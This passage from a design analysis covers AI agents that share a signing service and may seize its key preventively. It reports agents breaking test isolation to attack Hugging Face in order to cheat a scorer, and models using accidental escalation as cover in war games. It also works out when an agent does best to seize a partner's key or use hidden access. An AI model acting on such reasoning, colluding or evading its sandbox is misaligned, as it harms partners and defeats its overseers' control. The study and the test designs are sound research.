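In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling called for strategic forces that would not have to launch as soon as warning lights started flashing. A spare key in customers' devices would similarly let B wait after a warning.

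## Allowing for partners who are growing stronger and for access that expires

A partner that would lose by seizing the key today may still seize it preventively if it expects to be weaker next month. Suppose B's company plans to move B to a better model, which would make B much more likely to win a contest. B could promise to keep giving A a generous share after the upgrade, but nothing would hold B to that promise.

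### How large an upgrade peace can survive

Powell derives a general condition under which such a shift makes bargaining fail. Suppose the service earns 1 each month, and both partners value next month's income at a fraction δ of this month's. All present and future income is then worth Y = 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Let M_A(t) be what A could secure on average by fighting in month t, and M_B(t) the same for B.

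To keep A from fighting this month, B has to offer it at least M_A(t). B can hand over at most this month's whole income, which is 1. From next month B can secure M_B(t+1) by fighting, so A won't believe a promise that would leave B with less. The most A can expect from then on is Y − M_B(t+1), which is worth δ times as much today. A therefore fights if

M_A(t) > 1 + δ[Y − M_B(t+1)].

Because 1 + δY equals Y, this rearranges to

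δM_B(t+1) − M_B(t) > Y − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is the shift in power, measured as the one-month growth in what B could take by force. The right side is the surplus that peace preserves, which is the total to be divided minus what the two could secure by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift in power exceeds the surplus. Powell finds the same condition in other scholars' models of coups and long civil wars.

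Now let a fight destroy a share d of the service's value, and let the upgrade raise B's chance of winning by Δ for good. For very patient partners the condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d = 0.2 and even odds, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to A. If the upgrade raises B's chance of winning to 0.7, B will insist on at least 0.56 afterwards, which leaves up to 0.44 for A, so A can wait. If the upgrade raises B's chance to 0.8, B will insist on at least 0.64, which leaves A at most 0.36, so A fights before the upgrade arrives. With these values, A fights early if the upgrade would raise B's chance by more than 0.25.

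As before, this limit applies only if A makes the offers. If B makes them, A gets only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 after the smaller upgrade, so it would rather fight immediately.

Giving A long notice of a large upgrade does not solve the problem, because even if B pays A all of the service's income until the upgrade, A could still attack the day before. Splitting the upgrade into stages can work, as in the following example, which is not Powell's. Suppose the partners value income a quarter from now at 97 percent of income today. If B's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 next quarter, waiting is worth at most 0.379 to A, even with all of this quarter's income, so A fights because fighting is worth 0.40. If B's chance instead rises by 0.1 in each of the next three quarters, B can pay A all of the income for three quarters, which makes waiting worth up to 0.416, more than fighting. Stages a day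 apart would not help, because three days' income is too little to matter.

### When waiting itself weakens a partner

Powell's earlier condition for a first-strike advantage, 2f(1 − d) > d, has 2f in place of Δ, because a partner's chance of winning drops by 2f if it holds back and lets the other move first.

An expected upgrade makes this drop larger. Suppose either partner could seize the key today with probability π, and after the upgrade B could do so with probability π + Δ. Neither will accept less than it could get by seizing, so they can share only if

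π(1 − d) + (π + Δ)(1 − d) ≤ 1.

Powell does not combine the two shifts, but the formula follows from his assumptions. The table uses d = 0.2, and its containment times come from the race model, assuming a seizure takes half an hour.

| Rise in B's chance (Δ) | Highest safe π | Longest safe containment time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 50 minutes |
| 0.05 | 0.600 | 45 minutes |
| 0.10 | 0.575 | 41 minutes |
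| 0.20 | 0.525 | 33 minutes |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 30 minutes |

An upgrade of 0.2 is tolerable if moving first gives no advantage, but too large if A could succeed today with probability 0.55. A design that only just meets the limit for partners of constant strength therefore leaves no margin for the next model release.

### How often the stronger partner changes

AI developers often release better models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of language models' capabilities. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. If A and B run on models from rival developers, either might expect the other to overtake it within months.

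Each change adds to the risk of a dangerous shift. If one change in twenty moved a partner's chance of winning past the safe limit, there would be a 58 percent probability of at least one such shift in 17 changes.

Most changes of leader are small, however. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, or roughly two points every seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, but Epoch AI's analysis of how long leads last still puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Some changes also happen within one company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its own o1-mini, and these do not affect the balance between partners with different suppliers.

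The index also doesn't measure how well an agent could seize a signing service. A already has credentials, so a slightly better model may do little to help it carry out a four-minute lockout. But a release that made agents much better at finding flaws in the service could matter far more than its index score suggests.

The chance of regaining a lost lead may give A a reason to be patient, but the wait can be long. Anthropic lost the lead in September 2024 and did not challenge for it again until June 2026. If a seizure is permanent, even a quick return doesn't remove the danger. Suppose the lead alternates every seven weeks and the leader would win a contest with a probability of 0.7. With d = 0.2, A can secure 0.56 while it leads, and B can secure 0.56 when its turn comes. These add up to 1.12, more than the service's total value of 1, so A does better to seize while it is ahead. If the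 leader's chance were only 0.6, the total would be 0.96 and sharing could continue. A returning lead is more reassuring if a partner that lost the key could use its regained lead to win the key back.

The companies may also buy their models from the same developer, in which case a new release shifts power only until the slower company installs it. Companies that rely on freely downloadable models would have to wait longer. Epoch AI found that the best of these have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Even a one-day delay is long enough for a four-minute lockout, so the partners would have to upgrade at the same time to avoid a gap.

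### Paying to stay on guard

Partners whose relative strength keeps changing also have to keep guarding against each other. Powell shows that the resources spent on guarding can be a reason to fight even when nobody is growing stronger. Suppose the service is worth 1, and A and B each receive half and spend 0.12 on guarding. Sharing is then worth 0.38 to each. A fight at even odds with d = 0.2 is worth 0.40, because the winner no longer needs to guard against the other. If each spent only 0.08, sharing would be worth 0.42 and both would prefer it to fighting.

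In general, at least one partner prefers to fight if the two together spend more than d on guarding, and the limit is lower if preparing an attack improves the attacker's odds. Only spending that would end with the partnership counts towards the limit. Protecting the signing service from strangers doesn't count, because the service would need that protection whoever held the key. President Eisenhower considered a similar choice between guarding and fighting in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

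Power can also shift inside one of the companies. In another of Powell's models, the faction that governs a state may start a war because winning would help it stay in office. Suppose the team that runs agent A controls 90 percent of its company's earnings from the service, but would control only 10 percent if a rival team took over. The team has a 40 percent chance of staying in charge if the partners keep sharing, and a 90 percent chance if A seizes the key and wins. With even odds of winning and d = 0.2, seizing is worth 0.328 to the team and sharing is worth 0.21, although the company as a whole would get 0.40 by seizing and 0.50 by sharing. A may therefore attack B even when A's own company has good reason to forbid it.

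### Using access before it disappears

A partner that expects to grow weaker has to choose when to act. According to Powell, Hitler told a conference in November 1937 that Germany's relative strength would peak in 1943–45. He meant to act by then at the latest, but sooner if a good opportunity arose, and he attacked Poland in 1939.

A hidden way into a system presents a similar choice. If A finds a flaw that would let it cancel B's credentials, it could use the flaw now or save it for a more serious dispute, but the next software update might remove it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) model this decision in *Timing of cyber conflict*. Each year the stakes are equally likely to take any value from 1 to 6, and the holder of the access knows this year's stakes but not next year's. Persistence, P, is the probability that the access will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it now. Stealth,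 S, is the probability that it will still work next year if the holder does use it now.

The owner sets a threshold and uses the access whenever the stakes reach it. Let u be the probability that they do in a given year, G the average stakes when they do, and w the value of next year's gains relative to this year's. The access is then worth

V = u(G + wSV) + (1 − u)wPV,

which gives

V = uG / [1 − wP + uw(P − S)].

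A low threshold brings frequent but smaller gains and may expose the access over something trivial, while with a high one the owner may lose the access before using it. With w at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence, Axelrod and Iliev find that the best threshold is 3 when persistence is 0.9 and 1 when it is 0.4. An owner with short-lived access should therefore use it at once, however low the stakes. Greater stealth also lowers the threshold, because an owner whose access is likely to survive use loses little by using it on a minor occasion.

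A lockout has almost no stealth, because B will notice that it can no longer log in. With S = 0, the formula gives a best threshold of 4 when persistence is 0.9 and 2 when it is 0.4. This drop in persistence raises the chance that A strikes in the first year from 50 to 83 percent. If A kept its threshold at 4, the drop would cut the chance that it ever uses the flaw from 91 to about 62 percent. Because A lowers its threshold to 2, that chance falls only to 89 percent.

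Faster patching helps so little because in the model the owner always has one opportunity to act before the patch arrives. The partners would gain much more by removing flaws before an agent could prepare to use them. They should also avoid announcing repair dates, since an agent that knows the date knows when its last opportunity will be.

Hidden access probably expires sooner than it did when Axelrod and Iliev wrote. They cited a study in which other researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years, which implies a persistence close to 1. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws by itself. Axelrod and Iliev expected more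 searching to reduce persistence and bring attacks forward. The size of these effects can't be estimated from the new count, because nobody knows how many flaws remain and therefore how likely anyone is to find a particular one.

Axelrod and Iliev's historical cases illustrate their model better than they test it. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown flaws, so its persistence was probably low, and its makers apparently used it as soon as they could. But Axelrod and Iliev had to estimate its persistence after the event, and someone who favored a different explanation could have chosen a different estimate.

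Axelrod and Iliev also thought that China had used its control of rare earths too early. In 2010 China stopped exports to Japan during a dispute over a detained trawler captain. Japan released him within three days, and importing countries then invested in mines elsewhere. They concluded that China could not use the same threat again. China's 2025 export controls showed that it could, so using a chokepoint can weaken control of it far less than their estimate implied.

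The model assumes a single attacker that gains every time it uses its access. Neither assumption fits partners well. A security-seeker loses by seizing from a peaceful partner, so an expiring flaw gives it no reason to act unless it already fears an attack. But B might find the same flaw and use it against A. An A that fears attack would then risk losing its share of the service, as well as its access, by waiting.

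### Preventive attack between states

Researchers have asked whether a state might attack a rival to stop it from pulling ahead in AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China in a series of games. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds decisive new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, such as the misuse of AI. Because Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma, the results offer little evidence about countries that would rather share than attack.

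*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to expect preventive attacks as well as reasons to doubt them. States have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides may believe they would win. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

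However, leaders may dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction. The newsletter Import AI draws a similar conclusion from a RAND study of preventive attack, in which the danger depends on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's programme, and espionage could soon erase any lead. China has also not yet overtaken the United States. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI.

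*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that threats to attack a rival's AI projects are not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would also be unreliable, and there would be no obvious threshold for striking.

Most of these restraints are weaker in the signing service. A needs to take only one key, not destroy hundreds of sites, and B can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. A may also have a clear threshold for acting, which states lack, because it may learn the date of B's upgrade from a maintenance calendar. An agent that can read the service's code has no reason to dismiss a lockout as science fiction. The short life of a technical lead is also a weak restraint, because A could keep the key after losing the lead that helped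 it win.

The difficulty of judging a rival's strength does apply here. A may not know whether a new model raises B's chance of winning by 0.05 or 0.3, and under Powell's condition it would wait if the rise were 0.05 and fight if it were 0.3. The partners could reduce this uncertainty by testing each new model in staged lockouts before installing it, although a test that showed a rise of 0.3 would confirm A's fears.

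*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become resilient enough to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A spare key in customers' devices would do something similar for the signing service. It would reduce what B could take after an upgrade, so A would have less reason to strike before the upgrade.

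## Checking the theory against how people and AI agents behave

The calculations so far assume that partners work out their incentives and act on them. Real partners might attack when they would gain more by sharing, or keep sharing when they would gain more by attacking. Experiments on people and on language models have found both, though few distinguish seizing for gain from seizing out of fear.

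### People who attack with nothing to gain

To isolate fear as a motive, an experiment needs a game in which attacking a peaceful opponent loses the attacker money. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) uses a two-player game of this kind. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular summary of the experiment, each player gets 1,500 points if neither presses a red button. A player who presses it loses 100 points, while the opponent loses 1,000 points and the ability to press, so the only reason to press is to stop the other player from pressing first.

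Suppose that when both players try to press the button, each has an even chance of being first. Pressing then loses 100 points against a peaceful opponent and gains 450 on average against one that is about to press, so it is worthwhile if the chance of being attacked is above about 18 percent. Peace in this game fails Chassang and Padro i Miquel's test, because the gain from pre-empting a hostile opponent exceeds the loss from attacking a peaceful one.

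Simunovic and colleagues found that a significant proportion of players attacked, and Hey Sigmund reports that most did. Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes holding back as the choice that maximises a player's benefit, but that is true only if opponents rarely attack. If most of them do, the chance of being attacked is far above 18 percent, and attacking first is the better choice. The players' fear may have been accurate, but only because their opponents were afraid too.

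*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested 176 participants and found that they pressed the button out of fear, not spite. It made no difference whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used a game that is closer to a lockout. Two players earn money over many rounds, and in any round either can deactivate the other. The victim loses everything it has earned, earns much less from then on, and can no longer deactivate the aggressor. Abbink and de Haan found that mutual trust reduced hostility considerably. By comparing four versions of the game, they also found no sign of pure nastiness among players but a strong fear of it. The Hobbesian trap starts from a belief that some partners are sure attackers, and this result suggests that people can hold that belief when it is false.

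*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested preventive attacks in another experiment. A rising player makes an offer in each of two stages, and a declining player accepts it or fights. The rising player's odds of winning improve between the stages. Declining players fought less often when the shift was smaller and when the rising player could make a binding commitment, as Powell's condition predicts. High fighting costs also nearly eliminated fighting in some cases, depending on the first offer. Communication reduced fighting too, which the condition doesn't explain, since an unenforceable promise should have no effect.

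These results support the theory's account of what makes people attack. They are a poor guide to how often partners would attack, partly because laboratory players risk far less than people who have seized jointly held blockchain assets.

### Language models in a game that rewards attack

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested a similar game with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, an Anthropic Sonnet model and a Google Gemini model. In each round, all agents chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Games without an attack stopped after ten rounds, but the agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

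Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, by adding a third agent, telling the agents there would be exactly ten rounds, or letting them send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack. The last row, calculated from Chupilkin's counts of lone and joint attacks, shows the percentage of individual agents that attacked.

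| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| **All games** | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |
| **Individual agents** | 49 | 62 | 83 | 26 |

Adding a third agent would make an attack more likely even if each agent were no more aggressive, because more agents could attack. But each agent's attack rate also rose, from 49 to 62 percent. In the earlier calculation, three partners had more reason to attack because each received a smaller share. Chupilkin's agents had no shares to divide, so something else made them more aggressive, perhaps the need to trust two others instead of one.

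Telling the agents which round was the last had the largest effect. Sonnet never attacked in the basic game but attacked in every game once it knew the last round. Several agents explained this by backward induction. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so everyone attacks. Cooperating in the ninth round then protects nothing, so everyone attacks there too, and so on back to the first. Three quarters of these games ended in the first round. An expiry date in the partners' contract could have the same effect on partners who share a signing service.

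Messages appear to reduce attacks a great deal, but the timing of the attacks makes it hard to say why. Agents could not read each other's messages until the second round, and 33 of the 34 attacks in the version with messages came in the first round, as did 51 of the 52 in the basic game. Messaging therefore seems to have prevented attacks before anyone had read a message. Perhaps the agents expected to be able to cooperate later, or perhaps having to write a message changed their choice. After the first round, attacks were so rare in both versions that reading messages could hardly have reduced them further.

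The agents also explained their choices each round. In the basic game, GPT-5 argued that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Sonnet said it was doing nothing as a signal of cooperation. Chupilkin classified 28 percent of the explanations in this version as precautionary or preemptive and 51 percent as attempts to cooperate over an unknown number of rounds. These percentages underrepresent the attackers' reasoning, because games without an attack lasted longer and produced about 84 percent of the explanations. Chupilkin also warns that the explanations do not directly show why a model acted.

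We can't tell from the game whether fear mattered, though GPT-5's explanation sounds like fear. Chupilkin told the agents that attacking alone was the best outcome, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. This is the ranking of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent that would attack anyway and one that is afraid of being attacked make the same move. With three agents, GPT-5's explanation included both motives: attacking would bring the best outcome if the others were peaceful and avoid the worst if they were not.

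The instructions also didn't specify whether rewards added up from round to round. If they did, ten peaceful rounds might be worth more than one successful attack. Sonnet explicitly weighed continuing second-best outcomes against a single best one. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from how they understood the rules. With only 20 games per model and version, small differences also mean little. For example, GPT-5's drop from 95 to 90 percent when it could send messages is a difference of one game.

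### Models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in a more complicated conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

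Deadlines again made a large difference. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

GPT-5.2's opponents also misread it. In two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint in the same turn that GPT-5.2 escalated drastically. So if a partner has never faced a deadline, years of peaceful sharing would be weaker evidence about it than they first appear.

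Fear of a first strike did not push every model into attacking in a scenario built around that fear. In one game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, the only time a model did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more violent one. In another game of the same scenario, Claude observed that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated.

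Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the simulated games, and only the side that caused one knew it was an accident. Some models exploited the confusion. One reasoned that its accidental escalation might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. A designer therefore cannot assume that A would quickly reassure B if A's botched key replacement caused a false alarm.

Payne also found preventive reasoning, meaning arguments for acting before the balance shifted, in every game between a rising and a declining power. However, the models had been told that the opportunity might not come again, so they may have been repeating their instructions.

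In Payne's war games, no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time, which suggests that threats may not reliably deter a partner from seizing a chokepoint. But a model that refuses to concede in a war game might still accept a fair division of income, because partners that share a signing key can all do well, whereas each of Payne's games produced a winner.

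Two later works add a little evidence. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, describes informal trials in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini reacted to one another's moves. Even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into it, though Mazarr calls the evidence anecdotal. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models a single choice in the last round of a game, with instructions in different languages. Launching nuclear weapons is always the best way to win, so the study tests whether models will attack for gain rather than out of fear.

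Its set-up is still useful for testing agents. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models made a choice when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. An agent's refusal to discuss seizing a key is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to run the commands to seize it.

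### Agents that joined an attack together

Models have also attacked real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

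OpenAI published its own findings in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to analyse it.

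Many of the attackers had been given tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the test. They wanted to trick the program that scored their work, and hoped that data held by Hugging Face would show them how the program worked. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group find a way to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents.

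The incident shows that a large coalition can form quickly. METR looked at 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for several hours, and over 90 percent of them joined once others had shown that the attack worked. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

These agents had no gains to divide, because a way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Partners that joined to seize a key would quarrel over the gains, as Jervis expects conquerors to do.

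The attack on Hugging Face was not preemptive, because Hugging Face was not about to take anything from the agents, and the agents did not attack it to stop one another from acting first. Investigators would need more than an access log to identify a preemptive lockout between partners. METR had the agents' written reasoning, which is at least some evidence of what they expected.

The agents handled their own shared files more like partners. They developed rules under which one agent owned a file, others could be told to hold off, and anyone could veto a change. In one case, a file disappeared and its owner then stopped responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the other agent.

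At other times the rules failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, received none and went ahead. Another found that someone had changed its files after it had asked them to hold off. It suspected a reckless or malicious agent and decided to reverse the change immediately. Agents also impersonated one another by mistake. Some then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. These agents mostly wanted the same thing, and partners with rival principals would have more reason to suspect malice when someone broke a rule.

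### Testing one's own agents

A designer can learn more about particular agents by having them play games that separate greed from fear, such as the four suggested below. Each row shows what an agent receives, depending on whether it and its partner attack.

| Motive to attack | Both share | Attacks alone | Both attack | Is attacked while sharing | When attacking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 20 | 30 | Never |
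| Fear only | 100 | 90 | 40 | 10 | If the chance of being attacked is above 25% |
| Greed only | 100 | 110 | 20 | 30 | If the chance of being attacked is below 50% |
| Both | 100 | 110 | 40 | 10 | Always |

An agent that attacks in the fear-only game but not in the greed-only game is behaving like a security-seeker. An agent that attacks in the first game has either misunderstood the rules or wants something that the payoffs leave out. The fourth game has the same payoff ranking as Chupilkin's, so an attack in it doesn't show which motive the agent has.

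The designer can then replace the partner with a probability of attack that the agent is told. In the fear-only game, an agent that cares only about its average payoff should switch from sharing to attacking when that probability reaches 25 percent. An agent that switches at 5 percent is dangerously prone to attack, and a faster alarm might make it worse.

Other features need changing one at a time.

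- **Payoff of a lone attack.** Raise it in steps from 90 to 110 and note where the agent starts to attack. This shows how large a penalty would be needed to restrain it.
- **Number of partners.** Add a third agent twice, once with every agent's payoff unchanged and once with each share cut from a half to a third. Count individual attackers as well as games that end in an attack.
- **Horizon.** Run the same scenario with and without an end date. The date could be the end of a contract, a partner's upgrade or the day a credential expires.
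- **Messages.** Compare agents that can't send messages, agents that can send them but have read none, and agents that read one before their first choice. Chupilkin's design could not separate the last two at the moment when most attacks happened.

The agents should also face partners that run on other companies' models, as Payne's did, because the partners in a real service may have different suppliers. The agents should play both the numerical game and a version on an isolated copy of the service, where attacking means running the commands that cancel a partner's access. If an agent shares in the numerical game but attacks in the copy, the copy is the better guide to how it would behave in the real service.

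Twenty runs of each version are too few. An agent that never attacks in 20 runs could still have an attack rate of up to 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A designer would need nearly 400 runs of each version to reliably detect a change in the attack rate from 50 to 60 percent. That is practical for software agents, but the designer would have to repeat the tests whenever a partner changed its model, since Sonnet and GPT-5 behaved so differently under identical rules.

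## Learning from seizures of jointly held digital assets

People have sometimes seized jointly held money on a blockchain, and a few did so because they feared somebody else would take it first. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. It can hold money under the control of a smart contract, a program that pays out according to its code. Because every payment and vote is public, outsiders can often establish who moved first and when, which would be much harder after a lockout on private servers.

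People who dislike what has happened on a ledger can change the software that maintains it. A soft fork tightens the rules, for instance by rejecting payments from a particular account. A hard fork changes the rules in a way that older software rejects. If some people keep running the older software, the ledger splits into two with the same history up to that point.

### The DAO: taking the money to protect it

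The DAO was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. On 17 June 2016 a thief began draining it by misusing a function that let investors split off into a new fund. Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, announced the theft the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016). The stolen ether, Ethereum's currency, had gone into one of these new funds, and Buterin estimated that the fund's rules would stop the thief from withdrawing any of it for at least 27 more days.

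The thief took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $60 million, according to Protos' *The DAO hacked again, but this time it's the good guys* (2026). On 21 June a group of rescuers used the same flaw to take about 8.1 million more, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*. They wanted to secure the money before other thieves could take it.

The rescue was a preemptive seizure, and the rescuers had good reason to fear more thefts. The first theft had shown everyone that the flaw could be exploited, so anyone with the skill could copy it. The rescuers used the same method as the thief and took more than twice as much. An observer who saw only the withdrawals could not have told the rescue from the theft.

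Taking the money first did not settle who would keep it. BitMEX explains that the thief and the rescuers could have kept following each other into each new fund, leaving the money stuck until one side gave up. Either side could have automated this with a simple script, so neither could have won without outside help. Similarly, two AI agents that kept cancelling each other's credentials could make a signing service unusable.

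The waiting period gave outsiders the time they needed to help after their first remedy failed. Developers had proposed a soft fork to freeze the stolen ether. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) records that researchers then found the soft fork would let attackers overload Ethereum, and urged the community to decide sooner on a hard fork. On 15 July the developers announced that a poll of ether holders would set the default choice in Ethereum's main software. Ethereum Foundation's *To Fork or Not to Fork* (2016) says they had to act quickly because a change would soon become impractical.

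The hard fork took effect on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that it moved about 12 million ether from the thief's and the rescuers' contracts into a new contract that repaid The DAO's investors. Roughly 85 percent of the miners, whose computers add new entries to the ledger, switched to the new version. Because the fork also took the rescuers' ether, the investors did not have to rely on the rescuers to return it.

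The rescue came four days after the theft began, and the reversal came 33 days after it began. Buterin had estimated that the thief could withdraw after 27 days at the earliest, six days before the reversal. A waiting period just long enough for the response to go to plan would have been too short.

The reversal was also disputed. According to Fortune (2016), opponents complained that influential people who lobbied for the fork had put money into The DAO and stood to benefit. If customers or hosting companies are to decide who gets a signing key back, the partners should check what each customer or company would gain.

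On the day of the theft, Buterin advised developers not to put more than about $10 million into one contract unless the community could easily rescue it with a fork. Such a limit reduces both what a thief can gain and what a frightened partner can lose by waiting. Partners in a signing service could set a similar limit by giving each group of devices its own key.

### Steem: a freeze followed by a takeover

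Steem is a social media blockchain run by operators called witnesses. Token holders elect the witnesses, with votes weighted by tokens held. One company, Steemit, had held a very large stake since Steem's launch. In February 2020 the Tron Foundation, led by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, bought Steemit, including its stake.

Days later the witnesses used a soft fork to stop those tokens from voting. CoinDesk (2020) dates the freeze to Sunday 23 February, while The Block's *Tron takeover?* gives 24 February. The witnesses presented the freeze as a reversible step to keep the blockchain secure. One of them wrote in *Statement on Steem Soft Fork 0.22.2* that Steemit's stake had continually put Steem's governance at risk. The witness welcomed new investment but wanted the new owners to address earlier commitments to the community.

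The freeze was preventive, because the witnesses responded to what Sun could do with the stake and not to an attack already under way. A single purchase had given Sun the votes, so their fear did not need to build up through many rounds of suspicion.

Sun's side retaliated on 2 March. The cryptocurrency exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex committed tokens carrying more than 42 million units of voting power, The Block reports. The exchanges held most of these tokens on deposit for customers. With the exchanges' support, Steemit voted out all 20 leading witnesses, installed its own and ran a hard fork that restored the voting power of Sun's stake.

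The coalition lasted about a day. Binance and Huobi denied taking bribes and withdrew their votes, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020), and several Steemit employees resigned, including its lead blockchain developer. The exchanges changed course amid a public uproar, but by then the hard fork had already restored Sun's own votes. Software agents might not respond to an uproar unless their principals stepped in, and if the agents seized a key in minutes, the principals might step in too late.

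Sun might eventually have replaced the witnesses anyway, but the freeze gave him a reason to act at once, and the witnesses lost control about eight days later. Their mistake was to disable Sun's votes while leaving him able to get votes elsewhere. A partner that seizes preventively from a rival with other ways back into the system may start the contest it fears without improving its chance of winning.

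The two sides could also disagree about who started the conflict. A witness could point to the purchase of a controlling stake, and Sun could point to the freeze. The ledger recorded what each side did, but not which act counted as an attack. Customers who promise to help whichever partner was locked out first therefore need a definition of a lockout, agreed in advance, as well as a log that nobody can alter. A temporary freeze should probably count, because a partner whose access is frozen cannot be sure that the others will restore it.

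The exchanges also matter for design because they had decisive voting power that they had not previously used. In the signing service, a hosting company that stores both agents' credentials or a contractor that keeps a backup piece of the key could have similar unused power. Any list of the credential combinations that would give control should include credentials held by parties that only store them.

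### Beanstalk: a day's notice that nobody used

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to stay near one dollar, and people who deposited money with it could vote on proposals. In an emergency, a two-thirds majority could carry out a proposal once it was 24 hours old. In April 2022 an attacker deposited some tokens and submitted a proposal to transfer Beanstalk's assets, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*. The proposal was public for a day, and nobody stopped it.

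The attacker did not yet have the votes to pass the proposal, but got them at about 12:24 UTC on 17 April with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. The loan was for nearly $1 billion, according to *Beanstalk Farms Lost $182 Million Due To The Governance Mechanism* (2022). It gave the attacker 79 percent of the votes, according to Halborn's *Explained: The Beanstalk Hack*. The attacker used the votes to approve the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan. Nobody could respond between the vote and the theft, because both happened in the same transaction.

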